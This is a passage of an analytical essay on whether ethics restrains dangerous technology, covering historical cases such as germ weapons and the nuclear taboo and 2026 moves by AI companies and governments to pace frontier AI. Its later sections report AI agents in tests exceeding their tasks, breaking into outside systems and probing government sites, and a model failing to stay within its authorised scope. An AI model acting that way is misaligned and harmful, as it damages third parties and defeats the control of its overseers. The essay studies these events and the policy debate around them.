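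People in a race to build a technology often say that if they did not build it, someone worse would. But a thief can't excuse stealing a bicycle by pointing out that another thief would have taken it. People in the race may also appeal to the principle that *ought implies can*, usually credited to Kant, which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A single company can't stop every other company from building a technology, so it has no duty to do so. But it can decline to build the technology itself, so the principle doesn't justify joining in.

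Holding back may be possible but ruinous. A company that would lose its investors can still hold back, and so, strictly speaking, can a country that would then lose a war. We would hardly blame the country for refusing, but only because it would lose so much by holding back. This excuse depends on the size of the loss, so a company that fears for its market share cannot claim it on the same grounds as a country that fears invasion.

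The replacement excuse makes most sense as a claim about consequences. Suppose a careful company would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it built a technology. If it refuses, a rival with a 12% chance will probably build it instead. Building is then safer than refusing only if the chance of being replaced is above about 83%. If that chance is 80%, refusing lowers the risk of disaster from 10% to 9.6%.

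This calculation leaves out the possibility that the rival builds anyway and the careful company has only added another team. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, with *μ* = 2, full enmity and no information, a third team raises the risk of disaster from zero to 33%. The company may also be wrong to think it is more careful than its rival. In her TIME article, Grace imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because he expects to do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint too and may be thinking the same about him.

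Barnett and his co-authors, the founders of Mechanize, use a different version of the excuse. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. *The inevitability fetish* points out that death is inevitable too, yet few people conclude that they should hasten it. Even if full automation is coming, the founders also have to show that it will be good to justify hurrying it. They mention medical cures and great abundance, but *Water Above the Ocean*, written by someone who largely shares their determinism, objects that this part of their essay offers possibilities and no evidence.

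Some philosophers think that the excuse that someone else will do it anyway can fail even when going ahead would have better results. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support who is offered a job in a laboratory for chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the post. Williams thought that George should accept if only results mattered, but that judging by results alone overlooks the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do. This argument is persuasive for George, whose refusal would make little difference to the research, but less so for a government whose refusal might leave millions of people defenceless against an aggressor.

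In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that someone who kept the rules of peace where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". But he held that the rules still oblige people to want them to take effect, and that everyone ought to seek peace as far as there is hope of getting it. A country or company that cannot safely hold back alone can still offer to do so if others will, accept inspectors on the same terms as its rivals, and support a law that would bind it too. These steps do not give a rival the lead, so the principle that ought implies can does not excuse failing to take them.

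The philosopher Virginia Held made a related argument about groups in 1970. She thought that if passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building and no one can free him alone, they could be to blame for failing to organise themselves. Each person's duty depends on what the group can do together. Rival companies are harder to organise than passers-by, because each can gain by continuing while the others stop. But a company that claims it would stop if its rivals did, and then lobbies against a law that would stop them all, can no longer blame its rivals for its own failure to stop.

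The duty to seek agreement also falls on the rival. Americans often say their country can't slow AI development because China would press ahead. Grace pointed out that if this is true, China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger, because it could propose that both countries slow down and the United States would agree.

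## Have ethical norms changed what gets built?

An offer to hold back if others do the same is useful only if people follow norms and agreements once these exist. Evidence on whether they do comes from individual developers deciding what code to write and from countries deciding whether to make a weapon.

### A written code and 168 developers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and says the code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. A random half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards.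 The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, most of which came from questions developers had posted online. For each, they picked one of two actions or said they were unsure. In one, a developer could download data to a personal drive and finish the work at home, or stay late at the office.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, for students or professionals. In the dilemma about taking data home, 27 of the 29 students who saw the code chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who did not see it. Nearly everyone gave the careful answer even without the code, so it had little room to improve the answers. Other dilemmas divided people more, but with about fifty professionals in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large effect,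 roughly 27 percentage points on a question that split people evenly.

The participants also only said what they would do. The comparison group had just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a written code with a general appeal to ethics and can't show that both are useless. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no effect.

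Answers to one dilemma did vary with whether students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only during official tests. The dilemma involved similar software. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal were willing to write it, while some of the other students were. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways too, but a story about what happened to a real company may influence people more than a list of principles.

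More recent work has asked developers about ethics without testing a code in this way. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners about their ethical concerns and the obstacles to acting on them. It cites earlier findings that codes often give too little practical guidance and that companies can use ethical language to deflect criticism.

The experiment's null result for a written code is little evidence about the effect of law or professional sanctions, which carry penalties. The ACM can expel a member, but a programmer can find work without membership or a licence, whereas a doctor who loses her licence cannot practise. In 2017 an American court sentenced the Volkswagen engineer James Liang to 40 months in prison for his part in the fraud. The experiment also did not test training, since reading a page for a few minutes is very different from practising on difficult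 cases for a term. Some Volkswagen engineers objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities. They knew without a code that the software was wrong, but they might have needed protection if they reported it.

### Six attempts at restraint

Restraining a whole technology is harder, because many people have to hold back at once. The table compares six attempts.

| Technology | Who objected, and why | Rule | Enforcement | Record |
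|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Biologists who feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer or drug resistance | Voluntary pause on some experiments from July 1974 to February 1975, then safety rules | Other scientists, then research funders | The pause held, and laboratories occasionally broke the later rules |
| Biological weapons | Scientists and governments that considered spreading disease abhorrent and hard to control | Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 | No inspections | The Soviet Union broke it from the start and admitted this in 1992 |
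| Use of nuclear weapons | Peace groups, scientists, churches and non-nuclear states, because of mass killing and fallout | An unwritten taboo, with treaties that limit some uses | Public opinion, diplomacy and fear of retaliation | No use in war for 81 years |
| Human reproductive cloning | Scientists, churches and governments, because of danger to the child and human dignity | National bans from the late 1990s, and a non-binding UN declaration in 2005 | Criminal law in many countries | No confirmed birth |
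| Heritable genome editing (changing genes that children pass on) | Scientists, ethicists and governments, because of errors that descendants would inherit | National laws and guidelines, and a 2015 statement by scientists | Weak in China until 2018, then prison | He Jiankui's experiment produced three children, and nobody has confirmed another case |
| Mirror life (cells built from mirror-image molecules) | 38 scientists in December 2024, because such bacteria might evade immune systems | A call not to create it, with no binding rule | Scientists and funders | Nobody is yet able to build it |

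The recombinant DNA pause began in 1971, when the cancer researcher Robert Pollack telephoned the biologist Paul Berg to object to an experiment he was planning. Berg intended to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after the call. In 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment, and as far as anyone knows they all did. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions that depended on the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

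The pause is weak evidence that ethics can restrain technology, because it lasted seven months and everyone expected to resume. The rules that followed constrained scientists more. In 1977 a San Francisco team destroyed clones it had made with genetic material that officials had not yet approved. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's Harvard team, which was racing to clone the human insulin gene, took its work to Porton Down, a British military site, because it needed a laboratory with the highest level of containment. Genentech won the race using synthetic DNA, which the strictest rules did not cover. The rules therefore changed how competitive scientists worked, but they also gave an advantage to those who found a way around them. After years without an accident, officials relaxed most of the rules.

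### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The norm against germ weapons is older than modern genetics. In 1925 the Geneva Protocol banned their use in war, but not their manufacture, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. By the 1960s the United States had a large programme. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised the government on arms control, argued that such weapons were inhumane and also bad for American security, because they would give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing. President Richard Nixon renounced germ weapons in November 1969.

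The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Violations are hard to detect because vaccine makers also grow dangerous bacteria in large tanks. The treaty provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

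The Soviet government helped negotiate the treaty and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines but secretly worked on weapons, including anthrax and plague. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

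Nixon probably gave up germ weapons in large part because the United States could threaten nuclear retaliation instead. A defender of the strong claim could therefore say that morality restrained only the country that had little to lose. But the Soviet Union could also threaten nuclear retaliation, and it built the largest germ programme in history. Having a substitute therefore doesn't explain why one country stopped and the other did not.

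Distrust explains more of the Soviet cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who emigrated in 1992, said he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their own programme. As in the payoff example, that belief was a reason to cheat too, and without inspections nobody could correct it. Soviet leaders hid their programme because of the norm, but they did not stop it.

### Nuclear weapons: restraint without a ban

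Nuclear weapons are nearly the opposite case. The nuclear powers have never accepted a general ban on using them, yet no government has used one in war since August 1945. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) attributed this partly to a taboo, which she defined as the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, not the record of non-use itself.

In the 1950s many American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, the country's highest-ranking officer, predicted in 1956 that people everywhere would accept their use as soon as they could get them. But opposition was already growing. In 1950 some 500 million people signed the Stockholm petition to ban the bomb. A communist-led organisation had started the petition, which suited the Soviet Union because it relied less on nuclear weapons than the United States did. After the American hydrogen bomb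 test of 1954, many more people feared fallout, and churches, students and prominent scientists joined the protests. By the mid-1950s polls had begun to show that most Americans opposed using nuclear weapons first.

President Dwight Eisenhower's government tried to remove the stigma attached to nuclear weapons. In October 1953 it adopted a policy of treating them as available for use like other munitions. That month the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". For several years Dulles argued in public that smaller nuclear weapons could strike military targets without vast destruction. By the end of the decade, as Tannenwald shows, the campaign had failed. Eisenhower said in 1958 that the new weapons were tremendously powerful, but less powerful than world opinion in obliging the United States to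 follow certain policies.

These records are unusually good evidence that a norm had an effect. Dulles and Eisenhower did not share the taboo on nuclear weapons and wanted to be rid of it, so they had no reason to exaggerate its influence in private. Yet they counted it as a reason not to use the bomb. Governments later gave the norm some legal support. The United States joined a treaty creating a nuclear-free zone in Latin America, and in 1978 the nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1996 the World Court held that using them would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this was true for a state whose survival was at stake.

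Governments owned nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s and used none of them. They had already paid for these weapons, so cost does not explain the restraint. Fear of retaliation is a better explanation, but it does not fit every war. Tannenwald points out in *The Nuclear Taboo* that the United States could have used nuclear weapons in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, and neither enemy could have replied in kind. The same was true of Britain in the Falklands and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. She thinks that a small weapon aimed at Iraqi troops in the desert would have been militarily useful and killed few civilians. She argues that no explanation of the restraint is adequate without the taboo, though she does not claim that the taboo explains most of it, and she accepts that luck also played a part.

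Some of these wars are weaker evidence than she suggests. In 1991 the American-led coalition defeated the Iraqi army in a ground campaign of about 100 hours, so it had little need for nuclear weapons. In Vietnam the need was greater, but in 1967 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage there. North Vietnam also had nuclear-armed allies. The private discussions of the 1950s are better evidence, because they show officials weighing the taboo itself.

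The nuclear taboo may also be weaker than the long record of non-use suggests. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported an experiment in which Americans read about an imaginary war with Iran. A clear majority approved of a nuclear attack that would kill two million civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. People may answer a survey more carelessly than they would judge an attack in a real war, but the result suggests that it is risky to count on public revulsion alone.

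Recent events have also tested the norm. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents used drones to destroy at least ten Russian strategic bombers, by Ukraine's estimate, according to Digi24's *Mitul bombei atomice*, a Romanian account of a *Foreign Affairs* article. Russia had long said that an attack on such forces could bring a nuclear response, but none followed. Russia's restraint could reflect the taboo, fear of the West or a judgement that a nuclear strike would not help. The agreements around the norm are weakening. Wilson's *It's the bomb* notes that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and argues that Russian threats have shifted what governments consider acceptable. E-International Relations' *From Hiroshima to Ukraine* recounts that in October 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing after more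 than three decades.

The norms against nuclear and biological weapons have limited their use more than their manufacture. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union made tonnes of biological weapons, but no country is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale in war since the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. A nuclear explosion is impossible to hide, and a large epidemic would at least draw investigators, but a weapons laboratory can be disguised as something else.

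### Cloned and edited children

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. She was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts. Critics objected that cloning a person would endanger the child and the woman carrying it, and that parents might treat a cloned child as a product. A Council of Europe protocol banned human cloning in 1998 for the countries that joined it, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The United States has no general federal ban. In 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, claimed to have produced a cloned baby, but it never offered proof.

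The usual rival explanation, which Barnett and his co-authors share, is that nobody stood to gain much from cloning people any time soon. Most infertile couples, for example, can use other treatments. Yet some pet owners pay about $50,000 for a cloned dog, so a few grieving parents would probably pay much more for a cloned child.

Critics could also blame the lack of cloned humans on how badly the technique works. Chinese scientists did not announce cloned monkeys until 2018, and they got two healthy animals from dozens of embryos. But a high failure rate stops a project only if people refuse to accept the failures. The Scottish team could lose hundreds of embryos to get one lamb without breaking the law. Doctors who caused similar failures in women and children would face prosecution in many countries, so the technical and moral obstacles are hard to separate.

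Heritable genome editing is cheaper and easier to attempt. In 2015 scientists at an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use it in a pregnancy until safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement in society. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade implanting edited embryos, but set no criminal penalty. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The girls gained very little for the risk, because doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child.

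He had used forged ethics documents. Several American scientists knew or suspected what he was planning, and some advised him against it, but none warned the public. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment as soon as he announced it. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. A third edited child had been born by then. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

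The reaction may have deterred others. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, but the country's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. But interest has returned. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, raised about $30 million to research embryo editing, though it says it will not attempt a pregnancy until it has shown that the method is safe. The same year, three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year international moratorium.

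Embryo screening is the strongest rival explanation for the restraint on embryo editing so far. Couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so few of them need editing. That would change if editing could reliably lower the risk of common illnesses that depend on many genes, such as heart disease. Many more parents might then want it, and the norm would face a much harder test.

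### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. If it escaped and spread, it might kill people, animals and plants on a vast scale. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

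A group of scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for the work, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. They thought that building one was at least a decade away, so nobody has yet given up a technology that was within reach. For now the case shows only that some scientists will act early even when doing so limits their own research. They still disagree about how far related research should go. Mirror-image molecules might make long-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's machinery for making proteins, would help to produce these molecules, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

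### The technologies nobody remembers

Histories of technology record many more inventions than decisions not to build something. Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that this makes people too pessimistic about restraint. New weapons and failed treaties are easy to remember, while abandoned plans get little mention, if any. For example, the physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. People who do hear of an abandoned project may assume that it would not have worked.

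This bias can have a large effect. Suppose governments seriously considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 60 and gave up 40 for moral reasons. If historians know about nine in ten of those built but only one in ten of those given up, their books will describe 54 technologies that were built and four that were given up. A reader would conclude that restraint succeeds about 7% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

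The record can also make ethical norms look more effective than they were. A scholar writing in 1978 would have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, was still secret. Anyone who looks for cases of restraint will find them, but won't learn how often restraint failed.

A collection of technologies that were abandoned or delayed has to separate ethics from other causes. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Some of these countries were responding to pressure or protection from an ally. His longer list includes the flying shuttle, which weavers did without for thousands of years, apparently because nobody thought of it. It also includes early electric cars, which lost buyers partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine. In England, inventors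 and investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas says only a few cases seem to reflect real concern about risk, treaties, international standing or public pressure. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of potential harms to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses three candidates. The first is cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, which might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost only $1–10 billion. The second is nuclear power, where it estimates that safety oversight has made American plants about ten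 times as expensive to build. The third is infecting volunteers to test a vaccine, which might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner.

In all three cases, social norms seem to have been powerful, especially when regulators enforced them. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the rules might not have survived the scandal. Regulators also had little reason to relax their rules, because people blame officials who approve something harmful but seldom blame those who block something good. AI Impacts considers the current nuclear safety rules a grave mistake, so it isn't endorsing these norms when it describes them as powerful.

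In these cases, the people who could have acted were often not the ones who would have gained. A vaccine that arrived a month earlier would have saved many lives, but it might not have earned its maker more money. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. Taboos can also weaken quickly. According to AI Impacts, climate scientists had avoided research on cooling the planet, but after the editor of a major journal broke the silence, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years.

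### Where restraint held

Restraint was more reliable where other people could see a violation. Scientists who want recognition must publish their work, which is how the world learned about He Jiankui's experiment. Weapons laboratories benefit from secrecy, which may be why biologists' norms have worked better in universities than they did in Biopreparat. A clear line also helps, because anyone can tell whether a government has used a nuclear weapon, but inspectors and lawyers could argue for years about whether a tank of bacteria has a peaceful purpose.

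For a norm to work, someone also had to have power over the people tempted to break it. The Harvard team went to Porton Down because it needed to satisfy its funders, and He Jiankui went to prison because a state was willing to prosecute him. The developers in McNamara's study faced no such pressure when they read a code of ethics. In the nuclear case, the pressure came from voters and allies, and it worked on leaders who did not believe in the norm. The Soviet public could not pressure Biopreparat in this way because it did not know what the organisation was doing.

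Objections from inside a field seem to have had a lot of influence, probably because experts can recognise a danger early and their colleagues can't easily dismiss them as ignorant. Berg and Adamala both had something to lose from the restraint they recommended, which made them more credible. But the nuclear taboo owed much to people with no special expertise, and scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans stayed silent.

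The rival explanation is partly right, because restraint usually held where people gave up little or could get most of the benefit another way. Moral objections still mattered in those cases, as they did with Feenberg's steamboat boilers. A good alternative makes it easier to do the right thing, but someone still has to think it worth doing. No country in the six attempts gave up a weapon that it believed it needed to survive and could not replace.

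Maas adds that a technology is easier to abandon when developing it is slow and uncertain and yields no profitable products along the way. Mirror life is at least a decade off, but mirror-image medicines could make money well before anyone builds a mirror cell. If they do, the companies selling them will have a reason to oppose any rule against building a mirror ribosome.

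## What do attempts to restrain advanced AI show?

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI of its time, has few of the features that made restraint easier in the six earlier attempts. Each step towards a stronger model gives a company something to sell, the leading American firms are only months apart, and outsiders cannot see a training run as they can a nuclear explosion. On both the strong claim and the conditional claim, we should therefore expect ethics to do badly at restraining it. But if the conditional claim is right, developers should hold back more readily once they observe a danger rather than only forecast it, or can check that their rivals are holding back too.

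### A promise withdrawn

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This follows the reasoning of the payoff example, in which a rival that expects the other to race does better by racing too. The change is good evidence for Severino's prediction that groups drop the values that weaken their technology. But Anthropic made the exception for rivalry, which is one of the conditions in the conditional claim.

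By June, both leading American AI companies were talking about a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic called for the option of a pause. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes a post a few days later in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international body that could slow frontier development when needed. The same post listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share listing only days before its call for a pause option.

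In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Inc. Russia reported 1,178 signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other firms. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explains "pacing" as influencing when developers in a country or worldwide reach a given level of capability.

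Objections from inside a field have influenced research before, as when Paul Berg postponed his experiment with a tumour virus. But Berg postponed his own work, while the signatories asked a government to act. Jacob Coxon went further and resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, his former employer, of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic could replace him, much as the laboratory in Williams's story could replace George. Yet the blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits the resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. If he is right, Coxon had more effect on the public than on the research he left.

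### Pauses after incidents

In tests during the summer, AI agents (programs that pursue a task with little supervision) went beyond their assigned tasks and broke into outside computer systems. After the most serious case, in July, OpenAI stopped training one of the models involved. In August it began a two-week pause in some training of models meant for release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that the company's largest planned training run was also on hold.

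In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Soon afterwards, the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

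Harmful incidents or failed tests preceded these decisions and were probably the main cause of the restraint. In 2023 Altman criticised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, saying it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. In July 2026 he accepted that AI might have to slow down, and Inc. Russia reports that he compared the recent incident to science fiction and said no other had affected him as strongly. Anders would have expected this, since he thought people hardly respond to harm unless they can picture it.

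Companies also had a commercial reason for restraint. An agent that breaks into a stranger's network exposes its maker to lawsuits and official inquiries, and few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions. Steamboat owners had a similar reason to avoid explosions. This self-interest is useful, but it addresses only some of the danger. A company has much less commercial reason to hold back a model that does exactly what it is told, even if some users want help with an attack.

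### Amodei's case for a slower pace

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons. AI had begun to help build its own successors, and he feared that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving like those in the July incident could do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

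He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to learn how to make models reliably pursue the aims their makers intend, which is known as *alignment*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its limits on chip exports.

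Companies adopted the first step quickly. Anthropic committed to it on its own, and Altman promised to match it. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, the testing organisation, were working inside Anthropic by mid-October. Amodei explains this kind of adoption as a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then take an interest in the practice. If he is right, the recruits' moral convictions restrain companies through competition for staff.

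Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks this effect is real but suspects some candidates name a practice only because they want the job. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the lead in AI development to raise other companies' safety standards, and so speeds up the race for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Amodei admits this tension. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much safety the other companies copy, and Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's own standard is far too low.

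*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, describes what Anthropic had done since Part 1. The company had delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not going well enough. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later ones more capable.

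Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He called for a law because one company that broke the rules could endanger everyone. The law would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally, admit evaluators, and submit to tests by agencies or licensed auditors. Regulators could block a dangerous model's training, internal use or release. They could also stop companies from passing set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. He did not specify those levels. The law would also impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors, with an exception for safety work.

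The effect of such a wait depends on how long a model takes to build. Suppose each model helps build the next one only after the wait, and building then takes a fixed time. The number of generations in a year is 365 divided by the sum of the wait and the build time, both in days.

| Days to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
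| 5 | 73.0 | 19.2 | 3.8 |

Anthropic's 14 days would make little difference at the slowest of these speeds. Waits matter more as building gets faster, and Amodei compares them to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however fast each model was built. But it would not limit how much each generation improved on the last, and developers could keep using the older model during the wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, complained that the proposed waits were too short and would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The table supports him, at least for companies that now take several months over each model. If AI cut their building time from 120 days to five, they would still go from three generations a year to almost four with a 90-day wait.

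### His reasons against a full pause

Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first reason is a serious objection to a pause by one country. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A longer pause could erase that lead, but the objection doesn't apply if China pauses too. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. If he would not, his case against such a pause depends on his other two reasons.

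Of those two, the belief that AI can be safe matters more, because great benefits would not justify building something likely to kill the people meant to enjoy them. Mowshowitz finds that the essay does not explain why Amodei believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. The promise to stop also resembles the one that Anthropic withdrew in February. That promise at least named a condition, inadequate safeguards, whereas this one depends on what the company's leaders come to believe, and they have a large financial stake in what they conclude.

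### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned. They therefore proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show sufficient safeguards at each threshold. To pass the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the models do.

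They suggested using *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. A model that typically gives the actual next word a one-in-eight probability has a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki himself has admitted that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could thus stay within the limit while its models became more capable. However, Altman and Brockman also recommended using other tests.

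They did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They complained that OpenAI had been making costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. This is the problem of trust in the payoff example. OpenAI has promised to publish its own perplexity figures, which is a start, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

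Altman had taken a firmer position in September. In remarks reported in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he said that no competitive pressure on American companies should justify recklessness. He also said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. He still expected rapid progress, and by pacing he did not mean stopping.

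### What governments have done

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems but kept its rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. The Commission can demand information, test models and order a company to withdraw one from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, which is enough to change the payoffs. But the law mainly covers models that companies put on the market, and much of the trouble in the summer came from models still under test.

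In the United States, individual states have acted first. Illinois requires audits as well as the kind of disclosure that California requires. An audit can establish whether a company followed its procedures, but that helps only if the procedures were good. Mowshowitz doubts that such rules will have "teeth". He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy the California law while keeping another as its real policy, and that companies with less goodwill could game a required report more thoroughly.

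The federal government has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, so the accord's force depends on whether he cares about it.

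Four days earlier, the American government had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It doesn't limit what either side builds, and neither government has accepted inspectors. Still, it is a sensible place to begin, because rivals who can't report an accident to each other are unlikely to agree on inspections.

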